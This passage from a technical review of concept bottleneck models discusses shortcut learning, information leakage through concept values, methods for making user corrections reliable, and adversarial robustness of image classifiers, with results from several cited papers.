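Even full coverage of a concept list does not account for patterns missing from the list, because α averages over the images that a set of concepts gives rise to. If every yellow-beaked bird sat on water and no other bird did, the water encoder would get a perfect α, but the guarantee would not hold for images of those birds on land. Ruling out this encoder would require adding "water" to the list and labeling images of all four combinations of "yellow beak" and "water", each present or absent.

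### What the digit experiments found

Most of Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments use no concept labels, so they show how little training on final answers alone determines the concepts a model learns. When the task was to add two digits, which provably allows no shortcuts, a concept bottleneck model recovered the digits almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99. But it needed a small extra loss term that favors spreading the model's outputs across the possible concept values. Without that term, the F1 score for the digits was 0.74, though the sums were just as accurate.

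When the task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, the score was 0.90 for the answers and 0.09 for the digits. On computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the corresponding scores were 0.99 and 0.19. Even a system with the correct odd-or-even rule built in scored only 0.43 on digits, compared with 0.99 on answers.

Bortolotti and colleagues did add concept labels in one experiment. They trained a concept bottleneck model on the three kinds of pair described above and tested it on (even, odd) pairs. Some versions of the model also received "rule labels", which are true concept values paired with the correct answer and fed directly to the predictor.

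| Labels in addition to the answers | Answer F1, familiar kinds of pair | Answer F1, (even, odd) pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels helped a great deal, but the model was still unreliable on the new pairs. The training pairs did not determine the predictor's rule. The encoder is probably not the source of the errors, because it processes each digit separately and every digit appears somewhere in training, so labels for all ten digits should be enough to determine what it does. This result supports the argument about beaks and water less than it first appears to, because the concepts may well have matched their names even when the answers were wrong.

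The two kinds of label together brought the score to 0.97. But when the researchers gave the predictor the true digits of (even, odd) pairs, it scored only 0.69 on average, with large differences between training runs.

### Concepts that give each other away

The misleading pattern can also be another concept on the list. For example, birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024, *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*).

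The units of a concept bottleneck usually share nearly all of the network beneath them, so the tail unit can also use whatever the network computes to detect wings. If the two labels agree in 95 percent of images, a tail unit that relies on the wings is 95 percent accurate. Relying on the wings is reasonable when a branch hides the tail, and a birder would do the same, but it gives the wrong value for a bird with grey wings and a white tail. The problem is more worrying in the hospital case, where an encoder could do well on "lung lesion" by detecting tubes and wires, then miss the lesion in a patient who has not yet started treatment.

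When two concepts are perfectly correlated, their labels do not determine which feature each unit responds to. In one of Raman and colleagues' datasets, every digit has its own colour, and there are concepts for both digits and colours. The label for "digit 2" is therefore identical to the label for its colour on every image. The concept loss would be the same whether the two units responded to shape and colour as intended, the other way round, both to shape, or both to colour.

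Raman and colleagues did not test which of these happens, but they did compare the vectors that models learn for different concepts, expecting related concepts to have similar vectors. In concept embedding models, which learn two vectors per concept, 13 percent of the coloured-digit concepts did not have their partner as the nearest vector, and this figure varied a lot between runs. Retraining these models on the bird data produced different relationships between concepts each time. Training therefore doesn't reliably merge correlated concepts in the model's internal vectors. This is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because two units can respond to the same patch of colour and still have very different vectors. For more direct evidence, Raman and colleagues cite earlier work, also led by Raman, as finding that correlations between concepts keep concept predictions from truly reflecting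 whether a concept is present.

Relations between concepts can be useful too. Raman and colleagues made users' corrections more effective by also using them to fill in concepts the model is unsure about. If the user confirms a white body, for example, their method can infer that the body is not black. This inference is fairly safe because it rests on what the words mean. The link between lung lesions and support devices, however, depends on which patients a hospital treats and how, so it may differ at another hospital.

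### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Broader training data would leave fewer solutions open. If someone adds 200 photographs in which beak and background point to different labels, the water encoder is right on only 980 of 1,200 images, or 82 percent, and its lowest possible loss rises from 0.098 to 0.476. The beak encoder now has a clear advantage, and a network that relies on the water has many more exceptions to memorise. But the new photographs have to break the coincidence between beak and water, and another 200 from the same lake would change almost nothing. Someone who doesn't suspect that the network is using the water has no particular reason to look for photographs of ducks in fields.

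A more deliberate approach is to remove the correlation from the training data. In the original 1,000 images, counting each of the 20 exceptions 49 times makes all four cells of the table equal and cuts the water encoder's weighted accuracy to 50 percent, without any new photographs. This assumes that someone has labelled the backgrounds, and it puts half of the total weight on 20 images, which a large network can memorise. It also removes only the correlation with water, while the shape of the beak, the season and the photographer's habits may predict the label as well. Covering every combination of ten such yes-or-no properties takes 1,024 cells, and some combinations may not exist in nature.

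Designers can also restrict what the network is able to compute. For the digit tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues apply the same encoder to each digit separately, so the value for one digit cannot depend on the other. This rules out shortcuts when the task is adding two digits. The equivalent for birds would be to crop the image to the beak and give the "yellow beak" unit nothing else. This requires a reliable beak detector, which would itself need training and could learn its own shortcuts. It also requires the concept to be located in one place, and a concept like "large bird" may depend on the surroundings for scale. Even when the restriction works as planned, it may not be enough. Bortolotti and colleagues used it in all their experiments, including the odd-or-even task, where the network identified the digits very poorly.

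General-purpose additions to the loss were even less effective. On the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues combined concept labels with three such additions. One rewards the model for reconstructing the image, one spreads its outputs across the possible concept values, and one keeps its concept values similar when the image is cropped, blurred or recoloured. The third made the model less likely to lump different digits together, but none of them improved the concepts or the learned rule beyond what concept labels alone achieved.

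GlanceNets, a design that Marconato and others introduced in 2022, goes further and trains for alignment directly. It combines some concept labels with a network trained to reconstruct the image, and it makes no prediction when an input seems to contain concepts absent from training. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs a fair number of labels and that it aligns the model with the factors that generated the data, which may differ from the user's concepts. The check for unfamiliar inputs might also miss new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, it might let through a yellow-beaked bird in a dry field, because yellow beaks and dry fields each appeared many times in training.

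## When concept values carry more than the concept

The water encoder detects the wrong thing, but even an encoder that identifies every yellow beak correctly, in new photographs as well as old ones, can pass on information unrelated to beaks. This problem, called leakage, can occur because the label for "yellow beak" is 0 or 1, while the encoder's output can be any number in between. Values of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "yes", and the difference between them can encode something else.

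### What the bottleneck assumes

Predicting the answer from the concepts alone does not reduce accuracy if the concepts contain all the information the input has about the answer. A concept list with this property is called complete. Formally, the assumption is y ⊥ x | c, which means that once the concepts c are known, the input x adds no information about the answer y. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) write in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that this assumption typically fails in real applications. This is easy to believe, since few people could list every visible property that separates two similar birds.

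Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, usually in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(A; B | C) measures the same reduction when C is already known. A concept list is incomplete if I(y; x | c) is greater than zero, which means the input x contains information about the answer y that the concepts c don't provide. The model can lower its answer loss by recovering this information, and in a plain bottleneck it can pass the information on only through the concept values.

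Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer. This is what the predicted values reveal about the answer beyond what the true concepts reveal. Because the encoder computes ĉ from x, the amount can't exceed I(y; x | c). If the list is complete, there is nothing about the answer left to leak.

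### Two species with yellow beaks

Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common species, A and B, and its only concept is "yellow beak". Both species have yellow beaks, so the label is 1 on every photograph, and a predictor given only the label could do no better than chance. But the encoder outputs a concept value ĉ of 0.91 for every A and 0.97 for every B, and the predictor computes the logit for species B as 100(ĉ − 0.94).

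For species A, the logit is −3 and the probability of B is 0.047. For species B, the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.953. The model gets every species right, and it also gets every concept right because both concept values are above 0.5. The leakage is one bit, since the true concept gives no information about the species and the predicted value determines the species exactly.

When a user sees that the beak in a photograph of an A is yellow and sets the concept to its true value of 1, the logit becomes 6 and the probability of B rises to 0.998. The same correction makes the network classify every A as a B. Koh and colleagues' method for logits replaces a concept with a high value from the training data. It would do no better, because the high values all belong to species B.

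This arrangement lowers the joint loss. An encoder that outputs 1 for both species has no concept loss, but the predictor can then do no better than chance, which gives an answer loss of 0.693. The leaky model has an average answer loss of 0.049 and an average concept loss of 0.062, so its total is 0.080 with λ = 0.5. λ would have to exceed 10 before the leaky model had the higher total loss. But the encoder could instead output 0.991 and 0.997, and the predictor could multiply the difference by 1,000 instead of 100, which would raise that threshold to more than 100. A larger λ makes leakage harder to learn, but no λ rules it out as long as the values are continuous.

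Koh and colleagues' knee model with λ = 0.01 is probably a milder case of the same problem. Its grades became slightly less accurate when the researchers gave it the true signs.

### Leakage without joint training

In 2021, Margeloiu and others reported that the concept values of jointly trained models encode more than the concepts. They thought the training signal from the answer caused this and suggested training the encoder without it. Soon afterwards, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept values can still encode extra information when the encoder is trained that way.

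Their clearest experiment uses handwritten digits. The task is to tell whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts are "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concept labels were always 0, and a model that used only the concepts would be right half the time. They first trained the encoder without the odd-or-even answers, then trained a predictor on its outputs. The predictor was right 69 percent of the time.

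An encoder trained this way outputs low probabilities for every image, but the exact value depends on the image's distance from the encoder's boundary between "four" and "not four", which varies with the shape of the digit. An image's position along the main direction in which the images differed had a correlation of −0.72 with the "four" value and −0.67 with the "five" value, and a model given only that position classified digits as odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. The two concept values therefore roughly approximated a useful feature that was unrelated to fours or fives.

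The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. On an artificial dataset with two input features and three concepts, the true concept labels predicted the answer correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and the encoder's outputs did so 95.9 percent of the time. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the same outputs into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped to 89.5 percent. A hospital whose model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from a predicted value for "increased tremors" therefore can't treat the model's accuracy as evidence of how strongly tremors are associated with the disease.

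Another experiment leaves out a concept. The answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts are present, but the model has labels for only two. Half the time those two agree and determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the missing concept, so the best possible accuracy from the two labeled concepts is 75 percent. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83 percent, which seems to be a mistake, since their own network trained on the two true labels reached 75 percent.) A jointly trained bottleneck with two units exceeded 90 percent.

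The researchers then checked where the extra information was. They used the AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of the two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third, unlabelled unit didn't fix this, because it picked up the missing concept in only some runs. Even when the model had labels for all three concepts, each unit still predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65.

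Concept whitening did not solve this problem either, because uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other. For example, if u is distributed symmetrically around zero, u and u² are uncorrelated, yet u determines u² exactly. Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three concepts from any of the axes in a whitened network trained on digits.

Havasi and colleagues (2022) describe how training the predictor on the encoder's probabilities instead of the true concepts improves its answers but corrupts the concept predictions, making them less accurate and corrections to them less useful. To reduce this leakage, they predict concepts sequentially and add a side channel. Both are meant to provide the information needed for accurate answers, so that leaking it through the concept values improves accuracy less.

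### Do hard values leak less than soft ones?

Two surveys, by Sinha and Zhang and by Knab and colleagues, disagree on whether hard or soft concept values leak more. The evidence in the original work clearly points to soft values. Rounding a soft value to a hard one can't add information. In the beak example, rounding turns both 0.91 and 0.97 into 1, so the predictor can't distinguish them.

Mahinpei and colleagues made the comparison with meaningless concepts. They divided the space of possible images at random and labelled each digit image by the side it fell on. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

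| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard values | Accuracy, soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft values did better every time, and the gap grew with the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, the soft model scored not far below the 99 percent reached by a network that took the pixels as input.

The hard values also did much better than guessing, so Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that leakage may be a problem whatever form the values take. That goes a little too far, because a random division of the images can be related to the digits. Some of the 78 percent therefore comes from the labels and isn't leakage in Ragkousis and Parbhoo's sense. Under their definition, a hard value can leak only through the encoder's mistakes, because without mistakes it would be identical to the label.

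Hard concept values leak less than soft ones, but the encoder's mistakes can still carry information about the species. If an encoder labeled every species A beak "not yellow" and every species B beak "yellow", regardless of their actual color, the hard values would separate the two species perfectly. With one concept, a user would notice, since half the concept predictions would be wrong. With 100 concepts, each wrong 3 percent of the time, the errors could in principle carry up to 19 bits, and it takes fewer than 8 to identify one of 200 species. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that hard models can also leak through irrelevant concepts.

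Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about a concept, such as when a wing is half in shadow. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to preserve this uncertainty while preventing leakage. It rounds the values but also runs the encoder with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. On artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer, soft values gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage, while rounded values gave about 50 percent with or without dropout. On data with ambiguous or overlapping concepts, dropout made the rounded model more accurate.

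### Measuring the excess

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, since it was perfect in the beak example. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore measure information directly, with two scores. Concepts-task leakage is the information that a concept's predicted value has about the answer beyond what its true label has. Interconcept leakage is the same comparison with another concept in place of the answer. For concepts i and j, leakage occurs when

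I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y) (concepts-task)

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ) (interconcept)

In the beak example, the predicted value has one bit of information about the species and the label has none, so concepts-task leakage is one bit. Suppose the list also includes "long tail", which every A has and no B has. The list is now complete, but if the encoder still gives 0.91 and 0.97 for the beak, the beak value also reveals whether the tail is long, which is one bit of interconcept leakage. Correcting the beak value can then make the species prediction wrong even when the tail value is right.

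Subtracting the information in the true labels matters because some concepts, such as grey wings and grey tails, really occur together, and a good encoder's values should reflect that.

Parisini and colleagues found that corrections to concept values tend to fail in models with high leakage scores. They also found substantial leakage in concept embedding models, whose vectors can hold far more extra information than a single probability can.

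The scores are limited because mutual information with continuous values, especially long vectors, has to be estimated, and different estimators can disagree. Comparing one concept at a time can also miss information spread over several. Suppose two species both have a "yellow beak" and "webbed feet". An encoder could shift the two concept values slightly up or down at random, always in the same direction for species A and in opposite directions for species B. Neither value alone would reveal anything about the species, but comparing them would identify it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition covers this case because it takes all the concepts together.

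### A bottleneck in the diagram but not in the loss

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the concept loss, which rewards a unit for containing all the information about its concept but has no term that penalises it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be read from it. The network is called a bottleneck because everything passes through a few units, but nothing in training limits what those units hold.

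Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing term. Let zⱼ be the value that the encoder computes for concept j. Besides predicting the concept from zⱼ, the model must now be able to predict zⱼ from the concept. If zⱼ also tracks the background, knowing the concept won't be enough to predict it, and the loss goes up. Formally, the new term reduces I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that the value has about the input beyond the concept. For yes-or-no concepts it comes down to

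γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ (gamma) sets how heavily the term counts.

In the beak example, the encoder's values for A and B correspond to logits of 2.31 and 3.48. Since both beaks are yellow, the new term pulls both toward 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, which makes a gap of about 1.2 hard to use to tell the species apart. Corrections are also clearer now, because a user marks a concept as present by setting its value to 3.

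To test this, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some properties off the concept lists and measured how much the model's inner values reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the listed concepts explained. In one dataset of pictures of simple objects, the model had to name the object's shape, and the concept list left out its horizontal position. For birds, they kept 12 groups of attributes and left out the other 15.

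| Model | Leaked, objects | Shape accuracy | Leaked, birds | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

In the object results, the ordinary bottleneck identified almost every shape even though the listed concepts carry little information about shape. When the new term removed the leakage, accuracy fell to 24.9 percent, which shows that nearly all of the original accuracy had come from information that the listed concepts did not cover. The ordinary models also kept information that was useless for the task, such as the object's vertical position. The minimal models removed this information at every setting of γ.

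The evidence is much weaker on photographs. For birds, leakage fell from 3.8 to 2.4 percent, a drop only somewhat larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, it fell only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on such varied data. They argue that the loss of task accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because the predictions now rely less on unnamed information. Concept accuracy on birds fell only slightly, from 96.3 to 95.8 percent at the highest γ.

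Corrections also worked better in the minimal models, and those with low and medium γ gained the most. Correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck sometimes increased its error, even on photographs of the same kind as the training data. On a dataset of animals where all the models leaked very little, the choice of method made almost no difference.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

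Removing leakage lowers accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete, as it nearly always is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this loss is too large and often unnecessary, because some leakage is benign.

The definition divides what the encoder passes on into a part that a correction overwrites and a residual r that the correction leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

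- Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The residual holds everything about the answer that the concepts miss.
- Localisation: what each concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that a correction changes.

The beak model becomes benign if the encoder outputs 1 for "yellow beak" on every photograph and encodes the species in a separate unit r, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. With a logit of 6r − 3, the predictions are exactly as accurate as before. If a user sets "yellow beak" to 1, no prediction changes from A to B.

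To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the answer loss that the model has after a user has corrected every concept. In the original beak model, full correction gives both species the same value, so this loss can't fall below 0.693 and the trick with 0.91 and 0.97 stops paying. There is also a short proof that the extra loss produces sufficiency. The lowest loss a predictor can reach from c and r is

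H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by putting more information about the answer into r. The proof assumes that the predictor is flexible enough and that corrections don't disturb r. There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the unit that people correct is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else.

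The main experiment gives bird classifiers only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model has 500 extra unlabelled units and trains with the new loss. The experiment compares it with an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage.

| | Leaky model with the new loss | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model also responded well to corrections, while similar models trained without the new loss did not. This is strong evidence that corrections can work despite leakage. Even a network with no concept loss became correctable when trained with the new loss, and its chosen units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

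The evidence about interpretability is less convincing. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each predictor used for a species. On average, the leaky model and the independent one shared 4.31 of the five, while two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45. Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.01. So the leaky model seems to use the named concepts much as the independent one does. But 500 units with modest weights can have a larger combined effect than five with large weights. The accuracy figures suggest that these units matter a great deal, because the leaky model was right and the independent model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs.

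Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. That seems mistaken for a model whose predictor receives only the visible concept values. Those values may predict the species poorly, but they completely determine the model's answer, so a user can see exactly why it went wrong. With leakage, the user can't see part of the reason. Espinosa Zarlenga is more convincing in arguing that partial explanations are still useful and that many users would accept them in return for 26 points of accuracy. But Espinosa Zarlenga does not try to rebut the worry that leakage encourages shortcuts or makes corrections fail when the data change.

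### Correcting some concepts but not others

The new loss covers the case where a user has corrected every attribute, but few users will check all 112. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user has corrected only some of them. The paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, substantially qualifies the earlier one.

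It proves that correcting a concept can increase the error even when localisation and sufficiency approximately hold. For any error rate p below one half and any positive number n, there is a case in which the encoder gets a concept wrong with probability p, localisation holds exactly, sufficiency falls short by only the entropy of p, and correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least np. The entropy of p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as p does. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, sufficiency falls short by less than a tenth of a bit, and the correction adds at least 10 to the expected squared error.

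A correction can do this because the predictor learns from pairs of concept values and residuals, including pairs with wrong concept values. Suppose an encoder regularly misses the yellow beaks of juveniles, and the predictor has learned that "no yellow beak" with a certain residual indicates species A. Correcting the beak value creates a combination that was absent from training, so the predictor's output is unpredictable. The same can happen with a complete list of concepts if a user corrects one concept and leaves a related one wrong.

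The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. (Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the predictor also matters.) To see how often harm occurs in practice, Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any point was higher than with no corrections.

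In models trained with the loss for full correction, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, whereas in models without that loss it did harm. But 91.2 percent of the orders in which the concepts could be corrected still did harm at some point. The less a set of concepts revealed about the species, the more harm the corrections did.

To address this, they add another loss term that penalises any step at which correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. The term can change the residual and the predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by altering them. With both terms, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4 percent, and the average size of the worst harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. The drop in size matters more than the drop in share, because an order counts as harmful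 even if it makes the answer only slightly worse, and most of the remaining harms were tiny.

So leakage can be harmless to someone who corrects a model, provided that overwriting a concept leaves the leaked information in place and the predictor has learned to combine it with a mixture of corrected and uncorrected values. Even when corrections work well, leakage is still a problem for someone who reads the concept values to find out why the model gave its answer. Verghese and colleagues also chose the order of corrections at random, both in training and in testing. A radiologist would start with whatever looked wrong on the X-ray, and the experiments don't show how often that order would pass through a harmful point.

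## Robustness to small, deliberate changes of the input

Even if an encoder responds to a bird's beak and passes on only its colour, a change to the photograph that nobody can see can switch the encoder's output from "yellow" to "not yellow". An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for such a change.

Training on concept labels does not guarantee robustness to small, deliberate changes of the input. The concept loss measures the encoder's error only on the labelled photographs, so it does not limit how fast the outputs change near them. When an input holds thousands of numbers, small changes to each can add up to a large change in a concept score, even if the score changes at a gentle, constant rate.

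### Ten thousand small nudges

Suppose a model's score for "yellow beak" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The concept counts as present if the score is above zero. An attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each of the others by 0.01. Each change is less than three steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale and lowers the score by 0.0001. But together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0. A photograph that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the model no longer counts the concept as present.

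Random noise of the same size as a deliberate change barely affects the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. An encoder that passes a test on noisy photographs can therefore still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

If no pixel changes by more than ε, a linear score changes by at most ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|. Here the sum is 100, so no change smaller than 0.008 per pixel can alter the classification of a photograph with a margin of 0.8. This guarantee comes from the weights, not from the concept labels. Multiplying the largest rates of change of a deep network's layers gives a similar limit, but it is usually far too large to be useful.

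Sinha and Zhang also attribute adversarial weakness mainly to the number of input dimensions. The bird photographs have about 27 times as many input values as this example, so the same attack would work with weights about 27 times smaller.

### Fragile cues that really do predict the concept

It is tempting to think that a network with such weights has learned something meaningless, and that a label like "yellow beak" would steer it towards something better. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They divided the features that predict a label into robust and non-robust ones. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let φ(x) be a feature of the input, and let δ be any change the attacker is allowed to make. The feature is useful if

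E[y φ(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all inputs. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when the attacker picks the worst change for each input:

E[min over δ of y φ(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

The 10,000-pixel score can be a feature of this kind. Suppose each pixel is 0.008 brighter or darker on average when the beak is yellow, in a fixed pattern that matches the signs of the weights, and that other photographs have the reverse pattern. Each pixel also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody would notice the pattern, and a single pixel would indicate the right beak colour only about 53 percent of the time. But the pattern adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.008 = 0.8 to the weighted sum when the beak is yellow. If the unrelated variation is independent from pixel to pixel, it mostly cancels, and its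 standard deviation in the sum is only 0.1. The score is therefore almost never wrong on ordinary photographs, but a change of 0.01 per pixel is enough to reverse its sign.

To support their argument, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

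All of this applies whether y stands for a species or a concept. If a faint pattern predicts "yellow beak", the concept loss favours an encoder that uses it. This differs from a shortcut such as water in the background, because the pattern may lie in the beak itself and still predict the label in every new photograph. Cropping the picture to the beak or collecting more photographs of ducks in fields would not remove the pattern.

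### From the concepts to the answer

The predictor is easier to bound. If it is linear, with weight vⱼ on concept j, the answer's score z changes by at most

|Δz| ≤ Σⱼ |vⱼ| |Δĉⱼ|

The earlier two-concept model computes z = 3ĉ₁ + 2ĉ₂ − 4. When ĉ₁ is 0.9 and ĉ₂ is 0.4, z is −0.5 and the answer is "no". If an attacker can shift each concept value by at most 0.05, z changes by at most 0.25, so the answer stays "no". If the attacker can shift ĉ₁ by up to 0.1 and ĉ₂ by up to 0.2, z can rise by 0.7, which is enough to change the answer to "yes".

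To extend the bound to the pixels, let Kⱼ be the most that concept j can change per unit of change in every pixel. Then |Δz| ≤ ε Σⱼ |vⱼ| Kⱼ. The weights vⱼ are visible in a linear predictor, but the concept loss does not limit Kⱼ.

The predictor must be somewhat sensitive to its concept values, or a user's corrections would barely change its output. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports that standard bottleneck models are highly vulnerable to attacks on these values. A training penalty on instability made the models much more robust, with little loss of accuracy.

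The bound guarantees a stable answer when the concepts are stable, but the answer can also stay the same when the concepts change a lot. For example, if ĉ₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and ĉ₂ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, z is still −0.5, even though the second concept has gone from absent to present.

### Changing the concepts and keeping the answer

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tested attacks that make small changes to an input to alter the predicted concepts without changing the final prediction. In their example, the predicted value for one bone spur on a knee X-ray jumps while the severity grade stays the same. A doctor who trusts the predicted signs might then prescribe drugs or even surgery for a spur that isn't there, with no change in the grade to signal the error.

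They attacked models that classify images of handwritten digits, birds and knees, using 500 random test images for each and skipping those the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. An erasure attack is meant to remove one concept that the model had predicted. Because the knee signs are graded, erasing one counted as a success if its value moved by more than 2, a shift they considered large enough to affect a diagnosis.

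| Training | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The percentages are the shares of targeted concepts that the attack erased. Hybrid training fits the encoder alone for the first half of training and then both parts together. An ordinary attack, aimed only at changing the answer, erased at most 4 percent, so testing with such attacks alone would miss the problem.

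A second attack introduced false concepts. The joint bird model kept 92 percent of the attributes it had originally predicted and added new ones equal to about a third of the original number. A third attack both removed and added concepts. Only a fifth of the attributes predicted before or after this attack were predicted both times.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, and suggest this is because the answer's training signal lets spurious correlations into the concepts. The erasure results fit this well. But sequential training is not always safer. In the combined attack on the knee data, the signs moved by 1.06 on average in the sequential model and 0.57 in the joint one.

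It is hard to tell how visible the changes were, and therefore how alarming the rates are. The attacks had budgets of 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for knees, with no common unit. Doubling the bird budget to 0.4 raised erasure in the joint model from 65 to 99 percent, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets start to make the changes noticeable.

### Changing the answer and keeping the concepts

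An attacker can also change the predicted species without changing the reported concept. In the leaky beak model, the yellow-beak concept has a value of 0.91 for species A and 0.97 for species B. Raising the value by 0.06 changes the prediction from A to B, but the model still labels the beak yellow.

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, looked for image changes that alter a bottleneck model's answer but none of its yes-or-no concept predictions. They succeeded on 57.4 percent of bird photographs, but this is weak evidence about well-trained models, because their bird models had learned the concepts badly and made at least 15 concept mistakes on about half of the images. Their computer-drawn shapes are a better test, since the models did learn those concepts. The attack succeeded on 35.5 percent of images in the version with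 five concepts and 26.6 percent in the version with nine. A standard attack that was not designed to preserve the concept predictions succeeded almost as often, on 31.4 and 22.5 percent.

A model with hard concept values, each either zero or one, would be immune to this attack because the same values always give the same answer. An attacker could still change the answer by altering the input enough to flip some of those values.

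### Training on attacked images

Sinha and colleagues' defence, robust concept learning, is a form of adversarial training. For each training image x, an inner loop searches for a slightly changed image x̃ that makes the concept predictions as wrong as possible. The model then trains on both images with the original concept labels, using the loss

L = L_Y + λ L_C + α L_adv

where L_adv is the concept loss on x̃ and α sets its weight. They explain the weakness by gaps in the training data, since no collection contains black-winged birds of every size and shape, and they describe the changed images as filling those gaps. More ordinary photographs wouldn't do the same job if a faint pattern truly predicts the concept. The changed images do, because they reverse the pattern and keep the label.

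The defence cut erasures substantially, to 23 percent on birds and 1 percent on knees with hybrid training. Its benefit against false concepts is uncertain for birds, because the paper reports 23 percent in one table and 7 percent in another for what should be the same model and budget.

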